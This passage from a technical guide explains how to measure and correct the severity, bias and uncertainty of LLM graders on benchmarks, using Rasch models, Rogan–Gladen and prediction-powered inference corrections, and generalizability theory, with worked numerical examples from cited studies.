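- **Threshold** belongs to the step. If the step from 4 to 5 has a much higher threshold than the step from 3 to 4, an answer needs a lot more quality to take it. The steps therefore don't have to be equal.

If quality is 1 and everything else is 0, the log-odds are 1 and the odds are *e*¹, or 2.72 to 1. The chance of the higher rating is therefore 2.72/3.72, or 73%. If the rater is one unit stricter, the log-odds are 1 − 1 = 0 and the chance is 50%. Both percentages assume that the rating will be one of the two neighbouring ratings.

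On a scale with several levels, the same severity lowers the expected ratings of some answers more than others. For example, if the levels are 0, 1 and 2 and the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer with a quality of 1 has an expected rating of 1.40 from a neutral rater and 1.00 from a rater who is one unit stricter. For an answer with a quality of 4, the expected ratings are 1.95 and 1.88, because the answer is near the top of the scale with either rater. Adding a fixed number of points to a strict rater's scores would therefore correct some answers too much and others too little.

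A program estimates all the values together by searching for the ones that make the observed ratings most likely. The quality estimates are in logits, which form an interval scale if the model's assumptions hold.

### Why raters have to overlap

If one rater sees only model X's answers and another sees only model Y's, no formula can separate severity from quality. Y's higher ratings could mean that Y is better or that its rater is more lenient. The raters need some answers in common. If they both rate the same 40 answers and the first is half a logit stricter, the program can adjust for that difference in everything else the first rater judged. Two raters can also be linked indirectly, if each shares some answers with a third.

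Raters also need to overlap in the criteria they judge. If one rater judges only tone and another judges only facts, a low average for tone could come from a strict rater or a hard criterion. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per answer, but warn that this isn't enough if one group of raters works on answers that nobody outside the group rates.

Even with perfect overlap, the program can only estimate how strict the raters are compared with each other, so somebody has to choose the zero point, for instance by setting the average human rater's severity to 0. If all the raters are too lenient, the adjusted scores will be too high.

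Several automated graders can rate the same responses at low cost. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the study of essay grading mentioned earlier, 12 language models each rated the same 977 essays three times. All of the study's grading, including a second set of essays, cost about $460.

### Checking whether the model fits

The program can use its estimates to calculate an expected rating for each case. If the expected rating is 4.2 and the rater gives 2, the residual is −2.2. Fit statistics compare the squared residuals with the size the Rasch model predicts, so a value near 1 is normal. A value well above 1 means the ratings are more erratic than the model predicts, while a value well below 1 means they are too regular, perhaps because a rater's judgement on one criterion influenced their ratings on others (the halo effect).

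In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one such statistic, called infit, ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. The ratings on different criteria depended on each other too much for the model's assumptions to hold. The study therefore used the model only to describe the ratings and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

Thresholds can also reveal a bad scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments, such as whether the comment insults a group, dehumanises it or calls for genocide. The questions came from a collection of hate speech that 11,143 people had already labelled. On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before, because "strongly agree" should require more of the measured trait than "agree". The thresholds were out of order for the models' ratings of dehumanisation,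 violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed closely about violence, so an agreement statistic would not have revealed the problem. The usual fix is to merge levels, as the collection's creators had already done for the human ratings, reducing the genocide question from five levels to two.

The Rasch tradition handles poor fit differently from the rest of item response theory, the wider family of models that estimate a hidden quality from answers to test questions or ratings. Many models outside the Rasch tradition add a discrimination parameter for each criterion, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses one of them, the graded response model, to compare wordings of a grader's prompt. It uses this model instead of a simpler one with equal discrimination because a grader may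 be more sensitive to quality under some wordings than others.

Rasch researchers leave out the discrimination parameter on purpose. If a criterion doesn't fit, they revise the criterion instead of the model. Leaving the parameter out makes the scores easy to explain. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists the sufficiency of sum scores among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. If the same raters judge two answers on the same criteria, sufficiency means that equal totals give equal quality estimates. With a discrimination parameter, one answer could get a higher estimate because it did better on the criteria that more sharply separate strong answers from weak ones.

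The strict Rasch approach gives simpler scores, which is attractive for a benchmark, but a team that drops every criterion that doesn't fit the model may lose one that matters. For example, a criterion that checks for a safety warning may not fit because including the warning is unrelated to how good the rest of the answer is. It is better to report such a criterion separately than to delete it.

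### Where people and models find different answers hard

Residuals can also show which answers are hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,600 summaries of news articles, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They had 17 small open models rate the same summaries, then fitted one Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute residuals to get a measure they call residual hardness.

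Quality estimates from people and language models correlated at 0.372, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.145. When the researchers used only the experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.688 for quality but still only 0.092 for hardness.

Part of the gap may be noise, because a hardness value draws on ratings for one criterion, whereas a quality estimate draws on ratings for all four. But noise would not explain the systematic differences between criteria. Measured against each group's median hardness, 74.7% of the consistency ratings were hard for the language models and 50.8% for the people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the models and 57.3% for the people. Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for the models because it requires checking each claim against the article.

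Given this result, experts checking the grader's ratings of summaries like these should check more of those on consistency and fewer on coherence. The result may not apply to current leading models, since the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters.

### How much severity varies

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured the severity of 12 LLM graders on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which people had marked from 0 to 1,000. The study fixed its hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human marks on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points fewer. The choice of grader could therefore change a student's mark by 219 points on average, although all 12 graders had similar correlations with the human marks, between .47 and .56.

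The study also had 11 of the models mark 1,400 English essays. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained people who had marked each set differed by about 1%. The gap between the extremes of 11 graders will naturally be larger than the gap between two, but even when measured by standard deviation, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

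Not every comparison finds such a gap. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of ratings in an English language arts assessment, found that a language model's overall severity was similar to a human expert's. Severity therefore has to be measured for each grader and each rubric.

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer versions of graders, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its students would have appeared to get much worse.

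Subtracting a grader's average error helped, but not enough for decisions about individual students. With 100 human-marked essays to estimate that error, the typical distance from the human mark fell from 191 points to 160. Before the correction, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600, judged against the human marks. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. These errors remained because the graders also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

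Severity is separate from the halo effect, which appears as residuals on different criteria that rise and fall together. To test a remedy for the halo effect, the study had six of the cheaper models rate 125 essays with a separate call for each criterion. The typical correlation between residuals fell from .31 to .16. Separate calls therefore help if a team reports a score for each criterion, although the drop doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate.

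### Correcting human ratings

Human ratings need the same scrutiny, because teams test graders against them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed the ratings behind OpenAI's summarisation research. Fifteen trained raters had judged summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a simple method that copies an article's first three sentences.

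Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. Rater 10, one of the strict ones, also tended to give scores in the middle of the scale. The researchers gave each rater separate thresholds to capture these habits.

T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest average rating of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent the models, and that some looked good only because lenient raters had judged them.

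The data don't fully support that explanation. Most raters judged all 19 summaries of an article, so a rater who was equally strict with every source should have lowered each source's average by a similar amount. A large change in the ranking suggests that raters were stricter with some sources than with others, or that the method changed the scores. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, and separately fitted models don't share a zero point unless something links them. They also tried to fit one model to all the sources, but the program could not estimate it. They call the work a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that human raters differ than that the new ranking is right.

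### Why comparisons alone share no scale

One way to keep raters' severity from affecting scores is to ask them which of two answers is better, since even a strict rater has to pick one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal A's score minus B's score.

This formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Three excellent answers to one task can therefore get exactly the same scores as three terrible answers to another. The size of the differences isn't comparable across tasks either, because a grader may be more decisive on one task than on another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found the same limitation in experts' judgements of images. It uses comparisons to set the order and fixes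 the scale with ratings on which the experts agreed.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) use yes-or-no criteria to fix the scale in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They built the method for search engines, where the task is a query and the candidates are documents.

1. A language model scores documents in groups of ten. The program keeps only the differences within each group and combines them into a Bradley–Terry score for each document.
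2. The same language model checks each document against five criteria, which range from easy (the topic is related to the query) to hard (the document treats the topic in depth).
3. An item response model uses the answers to these criteria to adjust each query's scores:

calibrated score = stretch × Bradley–Terry score + shift

Each query has its own stretch and shift, which apply to all documents under that query. The criteria keep the same difficulty and discrimination across queries, so they connect the queries much as shared answers connect raters.

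Suppose the best documents for two queries both have a Bradley–Terry score of 2. If the stretch is 1 for both queries, and the shift is 0 for the first and −3 for the second, the calibrated scores are 2 and −1. In one of the researchers' collections, the criterion of whether a document directly answers the query had a difficulty of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1.16. The first document's log-odds of meeting this criterion are 1.16 × (2 − 0.71) = 1.50, which is a probability of 82%. The second document's probability is only 12%, so it is unlikely to be useful even though it is the best document for its query.

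To test the method, 46 people graded documents without knowing the scores or which search system had chosen the documents. Calibration raised the rank correlation between the average score for a query and the average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within each query stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from putting the queries on one scale.

The graders' questions were written to resemble the five criteria, which probably helped. The criteria alone separated about as many pairs of search systems as the criteria and comparisons together, though they left many documents tied. Ties matter little in an average over hundreds of tasks, so a benchmark may not need the comparisons, which took more than half of the calls.

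Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the method could also calibrate chatbot rankings based on comparisons. The criteria would have to apply to every task, so "answers the question directly" would work but a criterion about one patient's paracetamol dose would not. Scores are comparable only within one calibration, and adding new documents requires refitting the model.

### When severity is not constant

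A rater's severity can depend on the criterion, which complicates all these adjustments. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale set by people, all nine were more likely than the median person to label comments as hateful. They then estimated each model's severity separately for each of the ten questions, and 30 of the 90 estimates differed from the model's general severity by a statistically significant amount. The models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general severity would predict, but mostly less likely to find that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Correcting only for a model's general severity would therefore leave errors in both directions.

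Severity can also depend on the prompt. Reversing the order of the ten questions significantly changed the severity of four models, cutting their odds of choosing the next more hateful level by 24% to 46%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompts, scales and models. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), switching between two scoring protocols changed four models' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100. A severity estimate therefore applies only to the prompt and rubric used to produce it.

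Some graders are too generous to weak work and too hard on strong work. *LLM Judges as Raters* found this pattern in two of its four sets of English essays, no clear pattern in the third and the opposite pattern in the fourth. Where the first pattern occurs, the correction has to change with the quality of the answer.

A grader does the most damage to a benchmark when its severity depends on the model it is grading. Suppose models X and Y both have a true quality of 1, and a grader from the same company as X is one unit too lenient towards X. If this is the only grader, X's quality is estimated as 2 and Y's as 1, and the ratings can't be used to distinguish favouritism from quality. Adding an equal number of ratings from unbiased people cuts X's false lead to about half a unit, because a Rasch model with one severity per rater estimates a lead roughly midway between the one in the grader's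 ratings and the one in the people's.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to estimate this effect with a separate term for each pair of grader and model. In its example, a person and two automated graders score answers from two models, and each automated grader favours the model from its own family. The researchers simulated the data, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence of how common favouritism is. Estimating the extra terms requires many more ratings, and people must rate answers from every model to provide a standard.

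A team without enough data for that can still compare the grader's ratings with people's ratings for each model separately. If the grader rates most models 0.1 points too high but one model 0.6 points too high, subtracting 0.1 from every score leaves that model half a point too high.

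## Correcting the benchmark score and stating its uncertainty

Averaging over many tasks cancels a grader's random mistakes but not its leniency or severity. As a team adds tasks, the share of criteria that the grader marks as met settles at

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the grader marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model meets 50% of the criteria, this grader gives it an average score of 60%. If a model meets 90%, the average score is 84%. The average score is correct only for a model that meets 75% of the criteria.

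Grader errors also change the gap between two models. If the grader has the same error rates on both models' answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. Models that meet 50% and 60% of the criteria therefore score 60% and 66%. If the grader's specificity is only 0.5 on the weaker model's answers, perhaps because that model sounds more confident, the weaker model scores 70% and ranks above the stronger one. If the lower specificity applies to the stronger model instead, that model scores 74%, and the measured gap is 14 points rather than the true 10.

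An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this bias. In simulations with 1,000 answers, Lee and colleagues found that 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the bias vanishes.

A grader that agrees closely with people can still be biased enough to produce false differences between groups. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased graders, some of them severely biased, and tested for differences between groups that were equal. With ratings on five levels, false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a consistent grader adds little noise to hide its bias. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but one grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, compared with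 the 5% the test allows.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In Arawjo's example, which uses artificial data, new style rules improve an AI tool's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter. The grader gives longer feedback higher scores, so across 60 items the new version's raw score is 0.08 points lower than the old version's. After a correction based on 15 human-graded items per version, the new version scores 1.43 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

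### Two corrections for yes-or-no verdicts

Both common corrections use a calibration set, and the earlier table of 100 verdicts can serve as one. In that table, the expert marked 75 criteria as met and the grader marked 85. The grader's sensitivity was 0.933 and its specificity was 0.40. Suppose the grader then marks 80% of the criteria as met on a large batch of new answers that no expert has read.

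The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.60

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, subtracts the grader's average excess over the expert:

true rate = observed rate − (grader's rate − expert's rate in the calibration set) = 0.80 − (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.70

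The two answers differ by ten points because the methods apply different quantities from the calibration set to the new answers. Rogan–Gladen applies the grader's two error rates. With those rates fixed, this lenient grader's excess over the true rate grows when the new answers meet fewer criteria, because there are more unmet criteria to wrongly accept. At a true rate of 0.60, the grader wrongly accepts 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 of all criteria and wrongly rejects 0.067 × 0.60 = 0.04, an excess of 0.20. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the calibration set's excess, 0.10, whatever the true rate is.

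Which method to trust depends on how the team chose the calibration answers. If they are a random sample of the same batch, both assumptions hold, and the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 is due to chance in sampling. If they come from last year's models, the true rate may have changed. Lee and colleagues simulated that case by fixing the true rate of the new answers at 0.5 and varying the rate in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but the simulated grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, and a real grader's may shift when the answers change.

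Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how closely the methods are related. Both fit one formula:

true rate = expert's rate in the calibration set + *λ* × (grader's rate on new answers − grader's rate in the calibration set)

In the example, the corrected score is 0.75 + *λ* × (0.80 − 0.85). With *λ* = 0, the team ignores the grader and reports 0.75. Prediction-powered inference sets *λ* to 1. Rogan–Gladen sets it to 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 3 here and so triples the difference between the two batches.

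Power tuning, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, picks the *λ* that gives the smallest variance. For these 100 verdicts and a very large batch of new ones, that *λ* is about 0.49, and the estimate is 0.73. As the grader gets worse, power tuning moves *λ* towards 0, while Rogan–Gladen moves it towards infinity.

### Weak graders and wide intervals

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, a few calibration verdicts can change the corrected rate substantially. In the example, specificity is estimated from only 25 criteria, of which the grader got 10 right. The corrected rate would be 0.47 instead of 0.60 if the grader had got 8 right, and 0.68 if it had got 12 right.

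Lee and colleagues' variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen estimate makes the same point in general:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* new verdicts and *t* is the corrected rate. Sensitivity is *se* and specificity is *sp*, estimated from *m*₁ met and *m*₀ unmet criteria in the calibration set. A larger batch of new answers shrinks only the first term. For the 100 verdicts, treated as independent, with an unlimited supply of new answers, the results are:

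| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's verdicts alone | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Prediction-powered inference with power tuning | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

The intervals for the two kinds of prediction-powered inference assume that the calibration answers are a random sample of the batch. In that case the expert's verdicts alone give a fair estimate, and this grader barely improves it, even with unlimited answers to grade.

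*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration set is random, the samples are large, and the grader is imperfect but better than guessing. Power tuning improves prediction-powered inference further, and narrowed its intervals by 35% to 55% in the paper's simulations. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

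They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they kept 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) as the calibration set and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate had widths of 0.76 to 0.96, so they covered most of the possible range from 0 to 1. The widths were 0.35 to 0.44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 with power tuning.

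By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. These graders had a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46, and in that range even the best correction did no better than using the human votes alone.

This result is compatible with the case for Rogan–Gladen, because Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the answers being scored, while Lee and colleagues designed their method for calibration sets that are not. A team that can sample at random should do so and use power tuning. Rogan–Gladen is for teams with an older calibration set, a strong grader and some evidence that the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

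### Spending a limited number of human labels

A team that can pay for 100 expert verdicts must first decide whether to use a grader at all. Lee and colleagues calculate when a grader corrected with Rogan–Gladen gives a better estimate than the same number of expert verdicts used directly. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, however many answers it marks. When both are 0.90, the grader helps only if the true rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven models they tested as graders on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

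For power tuning, Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert verdicts the combination is worth:

effective number of labels = labels / (1 − *r*² × (1 − labels / all items))

In this formula, *r* is the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's. With 50 labels among 1,000 items and an *r*² of 0.4, combining the labels with the grader's scores gives an estimate about as precise as 81 labels alone would. With an *r*² of 0.6, the estimate is about as precise as one from 116 labels. The grader in the table of 100 verdicts has an *r*² of only 0.16, so adding its scores to the 100 labels gives the precision of about 120 labels at best. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and dropping the grader if *r*² is below 0.2.

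Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items for each model and regards 15 as the minimum. The team has to pick these items at random and keep them separate from the ones it used to improve the grader's prompt, or the correction will be too small. If the team wants to compare models, experts should label every model's answers to the same tasks.

A small calibration set can also understate the uncertainty of the correction. If the grader and the expert agree on all 30 items, the correction and its estimated error are both zero, and an error of zero is not believable. To address this, Arawjo adds two invented items for each model, one that the grader scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low.

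With Rogan–Gladen, a team can gain precision by choosing the mix of met and unmet criteria. For accurate graders, Lee and colleagues find that the best ratio is roughly

unmet / met = (1 / observed rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

If the observed rate is 0.80, specificity 0.90 and sensitivity 0.975, the ratio of unmet to met criteria is 0.25 × √4 = 0.5, so 100 labels should cover about 33 unmet and 67 met criteria. A pilot with ten of each can supply the rough error rates. But nobody knows which criteria are unmet until an expert has read the answer. Picking cases by the grader's verdict instead would distort the error rates the team wants to measure, unless the team reweights the cases afterwards. The method therefore suits teams that already have a stock of expert-marked answers. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, so the method doesn't suit it.

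Most rubric benchmarks report weighted response scores rather than a single rate of met criteria. Prediction-powered inference works for any score, but people must label the same quantity that the benchmark averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a case in search engines where this requirement isn't met. People judge single documents but the score is for a whole query, so the standard method fails. On a rubric benchmark, the simplest solution is to have experts judge every criterion of each sampled answer. The team then calculates two response scores per answer, one from the experts' verdicts and one from the grader's, and subtracts the average amount by which the grader's score exceeds the experts' from the benchmark score. This also accounts for the weights and for criteria with different error rates.

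### One calibration set for several models

Labelling 30 answers from each of ten models takes ten times as much expert work as labelling 30 answers from one, so teams are tempted to calibrate the grader once and apply the result to every model. That cannot repair a wrong ranking. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the same number from every score, which leaves all the gaps as they were. Rogan–Gladen would turn the gap between models A and B into

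corrected gap = (observed rate of A − observed rate of B) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction widens the gap between two models' scores but never changes which model is ahead. If the grader's bias has put the weaker model ahead, the correction will increase its lead.

Fiedler found an example of this in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models were Gemma 3 12B, which answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 71.8% correctly. Mistral Large read each model's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the right answer. Its sensitivity was 0.99 on Qwen's answers but only 0.75 on Gemma's. Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, which was really 4.8 points:

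| Method | Labelled answers | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen's only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Both models', twice as many in total | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with power tuning | Both models', same total as shared | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and gave it an interval that made it look reliable. Power tuning used the same number of labels and got the direction of the lead right, though its interval just misses the true value. Some of the grader's errors may have been fair judgements of poor reasoning that happened to reach the correct letter, but they still distort the score because the benchmark counts correct letters.

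Fiedler also derives the size of the distortion. If a team applies model B's error rates to model A, then in large samples

bias in A's score = [true rate of A × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − true rate of A) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's Youden's index

With Gemma as A and Qwen as B, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points. This comes mainly from the 0.24 difference in sensitivity, which the formula multiplies by 0.77 and divides by 0.38.

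Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, with intervals. If the interval for the difference in the index between two models excludes zero, they should not share a calibration set. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing one. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero and Gemma was 0.3 points ahead of the other model, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A team that can't afford labels for all ten models could label the two or three at the top, where the order matters most, and mark the other scores as uncorrected.

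### Dividing the variance among models, tasks and graders

Corrections need human labels. A team can also ask how far its ranking would change with different tasks or a different grader, and it can answer that from automated verdicts alone. The method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. It divides the variance of the scores into parts:

- **Model:** some models are better than others, which is what the benchmark is meant to show.
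- **Task** and **grader:** some tasks are harder and some graders stricter for every model alike.
- **Model by task:** a model does better on some tasks than its overall level would predict.
- **Model by grader:** a grader is kinder to some models than to others.
- **Residual:** everything else, including verdicts that change when the same prompt runs again.

If every model faces the same tasks and graders, hard tasks and strict graders affect all of them equally and drop out of the comparison. With one run per verdict, the error variance of a model's score is then

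error variance = model by task / number of tasks + model by grader / number of graders + residual / (number of tasks × number of graders)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the variance is 100 for model by task, 4 for model by grader and 100 for the residual. The last column shows the smallest gap between two models that is statistically significant at the 5% level, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

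| Design | Model by task | Model by grader | Residual | Error variance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 100 tasks | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 1 grader, 1,000 tasks | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 graders, 100 tasks | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 4.5 |

Using ten times as many tasks reduces the error variance by less than a third, because the grader variance of 4 stays the same. Adding two graders reduces the error variance by more than half and requires 300 gradings per model instead of 1,000. Even with infinitely many tasks, scores from a single grader could not establish a gap of less than 5.5 points between two models.

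To estimate the parts, a team needs a trial in which several graders mark every model's answer to every task, preferably more than once. A single grader with a single prompt is not enough, as with the reliability figures that Zhu examined. The team can then use a standard statistical program to fit a mixed model with a random effect for each part. Kishore (2026) demonstrates the procedure in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with code and simulated data, in which three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English.

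In Kishore's example, the quantity of interest is the quality of each request, and the wording of the prompt counts as another source of error. Repeated runs of one grader with one prompt agree at .91 to .94, which looks excellent. The generalizability coefficient asks how well a score would hold up with other prompts and graders:

generalizability coefficient = variance of interest / (variance of interest + error variance)

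For a single call it is .74. Five runs of the same call raise it to .78, and four calls with two prompts and two graders raise it to .88. The size of these gains depends on the variances Kishore chose, but repeated runs cannot reduce an error that a grader makes every time.

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the method to real essays. Two people and seven language models scored 120 pieces of writing by American students of Chinese. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and automated scores improved reliability.

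The formula also depends on what the team wants to claim. If the benchmark will always use the same panel of graders, and the score means "quality as this panel judges it", Kishore counts differences between graders as part of the result rather than as error. In the simulated data, the coefficient for three graders and four prompts then rises from .93 to .98. The higher figure is valid for that narrower claim, but it doesn't show that other capable graders would agree. If the score has to meet a pass mark, task difficulty and grader severity no longer cancel out, so the team has to add their variances to the error, divided by the number of tasks and the number of graders respectively.

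None of this detects a bias that all graders share. Kishore built in a preference for long answers, which raised the coefficient because the graders agreed on which answers were long. Only a comparison with the human ratings revealed the bias.

### What more tasks can and cannot buy

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports the largest measurement of these variances for language models, with about 350,000 judgements. The 42 systems in the main comparison were 14 models with three prompts each. Nine graders each rated every answer three times, from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The tasks came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had selected because systems differed on them.

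With a single grader and unlimited tasks, the generalizability coefficient can't rise above

ceiling = model variance / (model variance + model-by-grader variance)

For MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.60 across the nine graders, below the conventional standard of 0.80. Reaching 0.80 with 30 tasks would take 25 graders. But the nine included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, MT-Bench's ceiling rose to 0.798, and five graders were enough to reach 0.80. The other three sets had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93 with these six, so a single current grader can reach 0.80 on those sets with enough tasks.

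The grading instructions mattered about as much as the choice of graders. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some tasks, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same tasks, systems and graders. The number of graders needed at 30 tasks fell from 18 to 3. Anand didn't test rubrics with task-specific criteria in the main study. Such rubrics also tell the grader what a good answer contains, so they may well raise the ceiling too, but a team would have to measure that on its own benchmark.

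As the coefficient nears the highest value one grader can reach, it takes many more tasks to make up for having fewer graders. With MT-Bench's own instructions, two graders reached a coefficient of 0.75 with 30 tasks, while one grader needed 77. Reaching 0.78 took either three graders with 30 tasks or one grader with 209. One grader could not reach 0.80 with any number of tasks.

For a fixed number of calls, the best plan on MT-Bench under the general rubric was to spread the calls over both tasks and graders, with each grader judging each task once. That meant 30 tasks and four graders for 120 calls per system, and 108 tasks and ten graders for 1,080 calls.

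Asking graders which of two answers is better almost removed the problem. In a smaller test that compared 11 systems with the same baseline model, the ceiling was 0.986, so one grader was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each comparison has to be run in both orders. Comparisons also lack the fixed scale that a rubric provides.

Many published improvements are too small for these benchmarks to detect reliably. Anand found 17 papers that reported a gain on MT-Bench. The median gain was 0.17 points after conversion to a scale from 0 to 5. With one grader and the benchmark's full 80 tasks, a gap has to be at least 0.54 points to be detectable, and all 17 gains were smaller. That threshold comes from the general rubric and the nine graders, so it is probably somewhat too high for papers that used MT-Bench's own instructions, but it is unlikely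 to be about three times too high, as it would have to be for the median gain to be detectable.

Anand also nearly reported that graders never contradict themselves, because the service relaying the calls at first returned an identical stored answer to 99.8% of the repeated calls. Teams measuring run-to-run variation should check that each reply is new.

### Resampling by task

Formulas for confidence intervals usually treat verdicts as independent, but verdicts on the same answer are not. A model that misunderstands the question may fail most of the criteria. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with 20 criteria each, and a model meets 70% of them. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of 2 points. If the verdicts on an answer correlate at 0.3, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large, and the margin is 5.2 points.

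In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku had an error rate of 4.72% over 1,800 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu resampled whole questions instead, because answers to the same question shared a checklist, and got a wider interval of 2.6% to 6.9%.

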